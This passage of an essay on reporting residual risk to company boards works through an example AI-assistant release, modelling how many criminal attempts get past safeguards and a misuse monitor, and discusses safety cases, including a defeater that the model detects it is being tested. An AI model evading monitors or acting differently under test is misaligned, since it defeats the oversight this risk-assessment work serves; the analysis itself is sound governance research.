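Together, these give one additional costly break-in for every 20,000 attempts that get through. At that rate, the earlier bounds of 10, 99 and 650 attempts give an expected 0.0005, about 0.005 and about 0.03 break-ins a year. If the expected number is λ and break-ins happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which is almost equal to λ when λ is small. The chances are therefore about 0.05%, 0.5% and 3%. Depending on how the analysts treat the safeguards, the product is clearly below the board's limit of 0.5%, right at it or well above it.

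Those figures start from upper bounds. To get a distribution, the analysts ask the experts what they actually expect. After reading the test record, the experts give a 90% range of 3 to 300 attempts a year that get through, with a middle value of 30. They put the chance that each one leads to an additional costly break-in at between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 5,000, with a middle value of 1 in 20,000.

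If the two quantities are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the median estimate of the chance of at least one such break-in in the first year is 0.15%, with a 90% range of about 0.01% to 2%. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, a spread similar to that of the published ransomware estimate.

The middle value, 0.15%, is well below the board's limit, but the experts' overall probability of a break-in is the average of the analysts' distribution, which is a little over 0.5%. Similarly, someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should give the event a probability of 1%, the average of the two. An analyst who put only the middle value on a slide would therefore understate the risk by a factor of more than three.

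The board decided in advance to use the top of the range, so at 2% it would release the assistant only to checked customers. Some errors in the assumptions would not change this decision. For example, the two quantities might be correlated because skilled criminals are better both at getting past safeguards and at breaking into networks. With a correlation of 0.5, the top of the range would rise to nearly 4%, still below the 5% at which the board would delay the release.

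### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators learned in the 1970s that a summary of such a model can mislead badly. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The study used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures, to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

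The executive summary presented these calculations to the public as comparisons with other risks. By its figures, the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people was one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteor strike. According to the abstract of *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people widely quoted the summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe.

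In July 1977, the Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. This was partly because data were scarce, the study's team could not properly quantify failures with a common cause, and some of its statistical methods were questionable. The group also considered the summary a poor description of the full report.

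On 18 January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), it ordered staff to include the review group's report and the Commission's statement with any copy of the summary or the full study they gave out.

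In reply to a letter of 23 January (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024), the Commission explained that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. However, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast that month, told viewers that the Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of "a 1975 report claiming that risks from nuclear power plants were minimal".

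The Lewis group had praised the basic method and wanted regulators to use it more. Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. One accident cannot refute a probability of 1 in 20,000, but this one resulted from a small loss of coolant and operators' mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to risk. Its account of how accidents happen was useful even though nobody could rely on its totals.

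Like that executive summary, a residual-risk indicator is all that most of its readers will see. A company can easily copy the Commission's remedy by requiring that the indicator always circulate with a short statement of its reviewers' main criticisms.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

Wider input ranges do not solve the problem raised by the Lewis group's finding, because a simulation varies the numbers in a model but keeps its structure. If the analysts of the example release left out an entire way for criminals to use the assistant, it would be missing from all 100,000 runs.

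*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, offers a way to allow for errors in a model. The paper is about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider creating a dangerous black hole. A physicist's argument may put the chance at one in a billion, but that is the chance if the argument is sound. It could contain a mistaken theory, an unsuitable model or a calculation error.

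Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so the total probability of harm is the sum over the two cases:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument gives a probability of one in a million, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and would leave a probability of one in a thousand if it were. The calculation is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

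The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the figure in the argument. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The next table varies only the argument's estimate, holding the chance of a flaw at 1% and the chance of harm if the argument is flawed at one in a thousand.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Corrected probability | Corrected divided by original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
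| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The correction makes little difference to ordinary risks, but when the estimated risk is tiny, the correction is much larger than the estimate itself. A company that lowers its estimate from one in a million to one in a billion has barely changed the real probability, unless the same work also makes a flaw in the model less likely. An outside review that halved the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total probability. A second argument that reached the same conclusion through different reasoning would help even more. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and their errors were unrelated, both would be flawed only once in 10,000 cases.

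The formula needs two new numbers, and both are hard to estimate. A company could estimate the chance of a flaw from its record of how often similar analyses later needed serious correction, if it keeps one. To estimate the chance of harm if the argument is flawed, an analyst has to set the argument aside and use the remaining evidence. This chance is seldom 100%, since a bridge may be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed.

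In the example release, the analysts think there is a 10% chance that their scenario model has a serious flaw. Without the model, they would have put the chance of a costly break-in at 5%. With the model's average of about 0.55%, the corrected figure is

0.55% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 ≈ 1%

This is twice the board's limit for a public release, whereas the average before the correction was borderline. But the correction would count the same doubt twice if the experts had already widened their ranges to allow for missing scenarios. So the analysts should ask them, before the elicitation, to assume that the list of steps is complete.

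### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case can also be wrong, and its main claim often sounds absolute, as in "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable risk". A board needs to know how well supported the claim is. Safety engineers can express this in two broad ways, by listing what might be wrong with the argument or by putting a number on their confidence in it.

A defeater is an objection that would undermine a claim if it were true. Suppose the safety case for the example release claims that criminals will rarely get past the safeguards, because testers failed in 300 attempts. Possible defeaters are that real criminals are more skilled than the testers, that the model detected that it was being tested, or that the company changed the product afterwards. The company then tries to rule out each one. It could establish whether the product had changed by comparing version records,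 but it could probably only reduce its doubt about whether the testers were as skilled as real criminals.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this search for objections a central part of building a safety case. The builders look for support in the evidence and logic, then challenge the argument with objections, called defeaters. Some doubts will remain, and the builders judge how likely each is to matter and how bad the consequences would be. They aim for an argument to which nobody can raise a credible new objection that would change the decision.

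A list of unresolved defeaters gives directors something specific to ask about, unlike a bare "85% confident". But the list covers only the objections someone thought of. An analyst also cannot turn it into a percentage by counting, because one unresolved defeater may be enough for the case to fail, even if the other nine have been resolved.

To express confidence in a safety case as a number, analysts first assign a probability to each supporting claim. Suppose the case needs ten claims to be true and the analysts are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the same error would make all ten false, the chance could be as high as 95%. If no two claims could be false at once, it would be 50%. Analysts who agree on the probability of every claim could therefore give the board any figure from 50% to 95%, depending on how they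 assume the claims are related.

None of these figures is a probability of harm. A 60% chance that every claim is true leaves a 40% chance that at least one is false, but the product may still be safe even then. To get a probability of harm, one can use the 40% as the chance of a flaw in the formula for flawed arguments, together with a separate estimate of how likely harm is if a claim is false.

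In a 2017 paper in *Safety Science*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for calculating such confidence. They found that advocates usually demonstrated a method on an example where it gave a plausible answer, without an experiment or historical study showing that it worked in practice. They constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into use.

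In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They also found numerical confidence hard to establish, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. Murray and colleagues add that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining these confidence levels often assume without good reason that the claims are independent. They still believe their own ranges and simulations can support confident conclusions. That may be true of the scenarios they modelled, but a simulation adds no confidence that the list of scenarios is complete.

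Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to many safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. Developers of frontier AI tend to build the case at the end, from tests that found no problem. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer would struggle to challenge unwritten reasoning, and any percentage attached to the claim would be hard to interpret.

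They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. To prevent this, they propose starting the case early in development and keeping it up to date for as long as the system is in use. This would also help the company put a number on its confidence, because it would have a record of which objections had turned out to be right.

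The evidence so far supports showing a board a list of the most serious unresolved defeaters rather than a percentage. The list should state how each defeater would change the risk estimate. If analysts also give a percentage, they should present it as their own judgement, since nobody has yet shown that the available formulas improve on that judgement.

### The dispute over quantifying catastrophic risk

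Numerical estimates can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Murray and colleagues admit that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing them helps experts find where they disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "significant" may have very different beliefs about it. If one expects 12 ransomware gangs and the other expects 60, they can see that they disagree about the number of gangs and discuss why.

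The experts on the human panel disagreed about ransom payments. Some thought that an AI system good at hacking would also be better at finding damaging files and persuading victims to pay. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that law enforcement has professional negotiators who are far better than AI. This disagreement gives researchers a question to investigate.

Numbers also let a company compare an estimate with a limit it set in advance, as the example board does, or assess whether money spent on a better monitor would reduce risk more than money spent on checking customers. Events can also show that an estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly statistics show no rise, the model needs revision.

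Critics can answer that with so little data, the calculation may only restate the experts' opinions in a form that looks scientific. The ransomware results partly support this. Two panels used the same model and benchmarks, but their estimates of what AI adds could differ by more than a factor of ten because the panels started with different beliefs.

Boards may also be unable to get the number they most want, which is total risk. Murray and colleagues concede that decision-makers would ideally have this figure, but they had to make each scenario narrow to estimate its risk credibly. Adding up the nine scenarios would leave out every risk they don't cover, including attacks that nobody has yet invented. The method also elicits uncertainty about average harm, so it probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling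 such events separately.

Predictions are easiest to test for common harms. Ransomware attacks happen constantly, so analysts can check a forecast of their number within a few years. They can't check a forecast that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this decade, because the forecast is compatible with either outcome. They can still test some steps in the scenario, for example by giving people a practice task with and without AI and measuring the difference. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies. But these studies don't test whether the results of a practice task carry over to a real attack.

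Some researchers take a middle course. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place likelihoods in bands that each span orders of magnitude, which avoids claiming more precision than experts have. They also describe conditional estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead. One estimates how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. Readers who don't accept that AI will have this effect can still learn from the estimate.

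A board that releases a product has judged the risk acceptable, even if it refuses to put a number on it, and without an estimate nobody can tell what level of risk it had in mind. Even a rough estimate can help when the limits are as far apart as 0.5% and 5%. The same methods could not support a claim that the risk was below one in a million. At that level, the chance that the model is wrong determines the answer, and the critics are right that the figure would mostly be opinion.

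## Choosing between words, numbers and ranges

The scenario model for the example release puts the chance of a costly break-in in the first year at about 0.01% to 2%. After allowing for a possible flaw in the model, the analysts put the chance at about 1%. They could tell the board that a break-in is "very unlikely", give the 1% figure, or give the range. Researchers have tested how readers respond to all three forms, and words performed worst.

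### How readers interpret probability words

Sherman Kent's 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how US intelligence officials discovered that they read the same phrase differently. In March 1951 they warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent, who had helped to approve the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the planner had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had spent months agreeing on the estimate's wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

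Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of phrases that express probability. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. Their second attempt was a table with five steps, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%, give or take 5 points) to "almost certain" (about 93%, give or take 6). Kent also noticed that combining hedges lowers the implied probability. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should literally mean about 56%, which no writer intends. Some colleagues resisted the table as bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

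Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

Anecdotes like these cannot show how common such misreadings are. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the wording used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. The researchers showed 13 sentences based on an IPCC report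 to 223 volunteers from a university community, 60% of them students. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values it might have been meant to convey.

One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range printed beside each term, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

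Having the table helped only a little. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit. Some of that error may come from the wording, since several sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative.

Printing the range beside the word worked better, but many answers were still wrong. The share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions dropped from 53% to 41%, and the median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%. Readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves, so a writer can convey how uncertain an estimate is by changing the width of the range.

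A much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), gave similar results across almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words again brought their answers closer to the definitions.

An organisation can also choose definitions that match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that few official word lists have been tested empirically. They built one from what people in a US sample said the words meant in daily life. According to Budescu, British and Australian readers' interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions 26% of the time and the new ones about 40% of the time, so most interpretations still differed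 from the new list.

Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, so a director may read "very unlikely" as a much larger residual risk than the analysts meant. Another director may read it as practically zero. Neither will know they disagree, because both will remember the same words.

Budescu and colleagues also found that readers can disagree about the event as well as its probability. One IPCC sentence concerned a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, and people may differ over what counts as large or abrupt. The board in the example release avoided this problem by specifying a loss of at least $1 million in the first year. Without that definition, readers could take the same precise probability to refer to different losses.

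### Ranges, caveats and trust

Executives may worry that a range will make their staff look unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another saw the same figure with a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate the number and the people who had written the text.

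| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant, but the verbal caveat clearly lowered both ratings. When the researchers pooled all four online experiments, a range did slightly reduce trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the caveat reduced it by 0.55. The caveat also slightly reduced trust in the source, but a range had no detectable effect on it.

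In the third experiment, adding a range to a best estimate did not significantly lower trust in the number, but giving only a range did, and so did adding "±99,000" to the best estimate. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. Directors who read "estimated risk: 1%" will therefore probably not notice that the 1% is uncertain.

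A range alone may not show readers how uncertain an estimate is. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, and readers saw no more uncertainty in the wide range than in the narrow one because they had nothing to compare it with. Directors have the same difficulty with "0.01% to 2%" unless the company also shows its 0.5% limit, so that they can see the risk could be above or below it.

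On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change measurably.

Those figures all described the present or the past, whereas an indicator of residual risk is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or the number expected the following week. The forecast was about 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding a range did not significantly lower trust in either figure, but a caveat without a range lowered trust in both. In a second study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries,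 a range slightly reduced trust in a hospital admission rate but not in the people who produced it.

Neither research team found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. The argument for a range is that it gives readers better information with little loss of trust. Trusting the number less can even be the right response. If the analysts' estimate for the example release could be wrong by a factor of ten, a director who trusts it a little less after seeing the range understands it better.

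Stating uncertainty can also give people an excuse not to act on a risk. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) report that communication experts question whether telling the public about uncertainty encourages political inaction on climate change. In a company eager to release a product, the more likely misuse is to treat an uncertain risk as an unproven one. The board in the example release guarded against this by deciding in advance to use the top of the range.

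### Whether exact figures make a speaker look competent

An analyst who gives a range may lose little trust but still look less impressive than one who gives a precise figure, though the evidence on this is mixed. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (*Psychological Science*, 2014) reported that people take a more precise number as a sign that the speaker is more confident. That gives analysts a reason to write "1.3%" when the evidence supports only "about 1%".

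Earlier studies asked Americans about environmental health risks that the government had described with ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In one of these studies, about a third thought the government seemed less competent for discussing a range. But when van der Bles and colleagues asked BBC readers directly how competent the statisticians were, the range made no significant difference to their answers.

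These results suggest that most readers don't think less of an analyst who gives a range, but some do. On a board of ten, that might be one or two directors. If the chief executive is one of them, the analyst will feel pressure to drop the range.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested a common defence of vague language, that numbers give decision-makers an illusion of rigour and push them into rash choices. The experiments included national security professionals, the research subjects most like executives. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who received words. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the less accurate.

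A company should therefore worry more about believing its staff's numbers than about showing numbers to its board. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found strong overconfidence in the judgements of about 2,000 national security officials, which supports this caution.

### What rounding throws away

Restricting analysts to a few words, such as "unlikely", might limit overconfidence because it stops them from claiming to know the difference between 22% and 27%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether forecasters can tell such probabilities apart.

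Their data came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 participants made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. Most had a university degree, but participants were not chosen for forecasting skill. The researchers rounded the forecasts into the categories used in official language, then checked whether the rounded versions predicted events as well as the originals. Verbs such as "we judge" divide the scale into two categories, confidence levels into three, and the standard US intelligence terms into seven.

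Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result held for different scoring methods, for questions with short and long horizons, and when the researchers excluded extreme probabilities. It also held for a broad range of forecasters, so people did not need to be unusually educated or good with numbers to make fine distinctions.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the loss. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Take an ideal forecaster whose stated probabilities are always right on average and are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Her expected score is 1/6. Rounding her forecasts to the midpoints of k equal categories raises the score by the fraction

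1 / (2k²)

The score gets 12.5% worse with two categories, about 5.6% worse with three and about 1% worse with seven. These figures are for an ideal forecaster, and real forecasters differ, so they are not the study's results. They do show why two or three categories lose much more information than seven.

A fine-grained number is false precision only if neither the forecaster's record nor the evidence supports it. Friedman notes that when a general predicts a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses, nobody can tell whether the judgement was bad or the general was unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many forecasts of 70% and see how often they came true. Confirming the rate to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 320 forecasts. A forecaster with that kind of record can justifiably say 70% rather than "likely".

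No comparable record exists for the chance of a rare disaster after a product release. To show from experience alone that fewer than 0.5% of such releases lead to a costly break-in, a company would need about 600 similar releases without one. Evidence about the separate steps of an attack can partly replace that record, as it does in the scenario model, but each step then needs its own evidence. The analysts' middle estimate is 0.15%, but the range around it spans a factor of 200, so they can barely defend the first significant digit and cannot defend the second.

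The tournament also provides little evidence about how well people forecast probabilities this small. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.00008, although she has overstated the risk tenfold and moved it across the board's limit. Someone could therefore do very well in such a tournament and still be unable to make the distinctions that matter most for severe harms.

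### Separating likelihood from evidence confidence

Readers cannot judge from a probability alone how much evidence supports it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and everyone can be confident of that figure. Someone who knows nothing about two candidates for a job may also give each a 50% chance, but one conversation with them could completely change that estimate. Several organisations therefore ask analysts to rate likelihood separately from their confidence in the evidence.

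The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Its confidence levels run from very low to very high and depend on how strong the evidence is and how far the experts agree. US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gives seven likelihood terms and calls for a separate explanation of confidence, based on the analyst's sources, logic and understanding of the topic. The UK intelligence community's "probability yardstick" also has seven terms but covers only likelihood, so a writer has to add any statement of confidence.

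| IPCC | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely: below 10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely: below 33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40–50% |
| Likely: above 66% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
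| Very likely: above 90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: above 99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% or more |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 and the UK yardstick but not under the IPCC's scale. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but "unlikely" under the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's categories also overlap, since anything below 1% is also below 10% and below 33%. Budescu recommended that the IPCC remove the overlaps and always print the numbers. The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its bands, so analysts don't have to argue about whether a risk is 20% or 21%, but they have no word for a 22% risk.

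ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Writers also confuse them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point to the 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which included a table of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. Those judgements instead described agencies as having "high confidence" or "moderate confidence", which a reader could easily take for probabilities.

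Ratings of likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, illustrates this with two invented forecasts. It considers it plausible to say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another tomorrow, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

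For the same reason, a director should be suspicious of "almost no chance, low confidence", unless there is some independent reason to think the event is rare. Low confidence in an argument for safety should raise the estimate itself. In the example release, allowing for a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the scenario model raised the estimate to about 1%, and a 50% chance would have raised it to about 2.8%. A company shouldn't keep the small number and record all its doubts in a separate confidence rating. Once the analysts have corrected the estimate, the confidence rating is still useful for showing the board that new evidence could change the estimate a great deal.

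Here is how the analysts might report their estimate under each scheme, with the decisions that a reader could draw from the wording alone.

| Scheme | Statement | Decisions that fit the band |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "A costly break-in in the first year is very unlikely (low confidence)." | Public release, checked customers only, or delay |
| ICD 203 | "There is almost no chance of a costly break-in in the first year. We have low confidence in this judgement because nobody has measured how many criminals will try." | Checked customers only |
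| UK yardstick | "There is a remote chance of a costly break-in in the first year." A separate sentence would give the confidence. | Public release or checked customers only |

Under the IPCC's scheme, the analysts can't use "exceptionally unlikely", because their range extends above 1%. They can use "very unlikely", but it covers all probabilities up to 10%, so it fits all three of the board's decisions. ICD 203 seems to give a clear answer only because its table has no term for probabilities below 1%, while the analysts' range starts at 0.01%.

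None of the three schemes has a boundary at 0.5%, where the board's decision changes. They were designed for questions such as whether a country will invade its neighbour, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% rarely matters. A company that calls a catastrophic risk "very low", as Anthropic has done, needs bands for much lower probabilities.

Analysts may also not follow such schemes. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's experience, but it fits the missing terms in the 2017 assessment. The practitioner also objects that the framework asks analysts to make overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points. That objection is overstated, since most of the bands are 10 to 25 points wide, and the tournament results suggest that people can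 make finer distinctions than that.

### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments are weaker evidence about boards than their large samples suggest. Budescu and colleagues mostly studied students and other people around a university, and van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues studied the general public. A director has more time than a BBC reader, can question the analyst and bears legal responsibility for the result, any of which might reduce misreading. Directors also have incentives that the students reading about sea levels did not, such as a wish to approve a profitable product. The national security professionals are a closer match, but they were answering surveys, and their field has its own habits of writing about risk.

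The probabilities are a bigger problem. The least likely term that Budescu and colleagues tested means anything below 10%, but the board in the example release cares about the difference between 0.1% and 1%. People may treat both as "basically zero", or react to the size of the harm and ignore the number. In the experiments on trust, the top of a range was at most about twelve times the bottom, but in the analysts' range it is 200 times the bottom. A reader who accepts "3.7% to 4.1%" without losing trust may react differently to "0.01% to 2%".

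A company can easily test a draft statement before the meeting by showing it to a few directors separately and asking each one what chance of a break-in it describes and what they would decide. If the answers differ as widely as those of Kent's colleagues, the company should rewrite the statement. The sample would be too small for a published experiment, but the test is still useful because these directors will vote on the decision.

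### A rule for choosing the form

Budescu and colleagues argue that the precision of a statement should match the precision of the evidence. For a board, the form should also depend on where the decision changes. Taken together, these give a workable rule:

- If a long record of similar forecasts or a measured frequency supports the digits, give a single figure and say what record supports it.
- If the evidence supports only a rough estimate, give a rounded best estimate with a range, and print the board's limit beside them. Add a word only if the company has defined it with bands that change where the decision changes.
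- If the analysts can't defend even a wide range, say that the harm is possible, give no odds and name the missing evidence. The board then has to decide on other grounds, such as a capability threshold.
- In every case, state evidence confidence in its own sentence, with the main reason for it.

The third case follows Kent, who wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events to which they could attach no odds, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". He also said that when officials demanded figures nobody could know, his office labelled them assumptions for planning, and once printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. The 10,000 criminal attempts a year in the example release are also an assumption and should be clearly labelled as one.

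The estimate for the example release belongs to the second case. The analysts could write: "The chance of a costly break-in in the first year is about 1%, which is above the 0.5% limit for a public release. Our scenario model gives a range of 0.01% to 2%, which does not allow for a flaw in the model itself." They would state separately that evidence confidence is low, because nobody knows how many criminals will try or how many of those who beat the safeguards will also escape the monitor. "Very unlikely" would be too vague, because a director could use it to justify any of the three decisions.

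## Writing the board page

The analysts assessing the example release can now give their estimate in one sentence and their evidence confidence in another. A director who read only those two sentences would not know what management wanted her to approve, which assumptions mattered most or whether any of the analysts disagreed. One page has room for all of this if the writer leaves out the calculations and says where to find them.

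### The parts of the page and their order

The page starts with the decision requested of the board, for example "limit the first release to checked customers". A director who sees the estimate first may spend the discussion on whether 1% is a lot, rather than on the more useful question of whether it is above the limit. ODNI's analytic standards for US intelligence also put the main message up front. Under the same standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", which rules out a page that lists considerations on both sides without recommending anything.

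The page then states the risk in one sentence that gives the harm, the period and the scope. In the example release, that sentence must include the $1 million loss and the first year. It must also say "public release", because a release to checked customers would carry a different risk.

The estimate comes next, as a range or a defined level, with the board's limit beside it. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, part of the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit for British government analysts, advises them not to present a range as final if they know it leaves out substantial uncertainties. The analysts' range of 0.01% to 2% leaves out the chance of a flaw in the scenario model, so the page has to mention this beside the range. The toolkit also warns that a bare range may suggest that every value in it is equally likely, while a range around a best estimate may suggest a peak in the middle.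 Both would be wrong here, because the model gives even odds that the chance is below 0.15%.

Confidence in the evidence gets its own line, because readers confuse it with likelihood when the two share a sentence. Leaving out the confidence rating is worse. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials in which 2,140 Americans saw an infographic on whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less, and thought eye protection less effective, than people told nothing about its quality. The differences were small (0.25 and 0.19 standard deviations), but they suggest that readers give weak evidence too much credit when nobody tells them it is weak.

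The line on confidence in the evidence should go near the top of the page. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, a report on a randomised trial, suggests that a statement on the quality of evidence might work better at the start of a section than at the end. The trial did not test this, but moving the line takes little effort.

The page then lists the two or three assumptions that most affect the estimate. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit calls a long list of caveats unhelpful and recommends giving a few that matter to the decision and explaining what they mean for it. An analyst can find the most important assumptions by changing one at a time to its plausible extreme and seeing how far the estimate moves. In the example release, assuming that the monitor fails whenever the safeguards do raises the estimated number of unblocked and unflagged attempts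 by a factor of about 10, and assuming that each tester's attempts resemble one another raises it by a factor of 6.5. Moving the monitor's miss rate from the observed 6% to the top of its interval raises the estimate by a factor of only 1.7, so the page omits that uncertainty, even though it is the only one of the three with a proper statistical interval.

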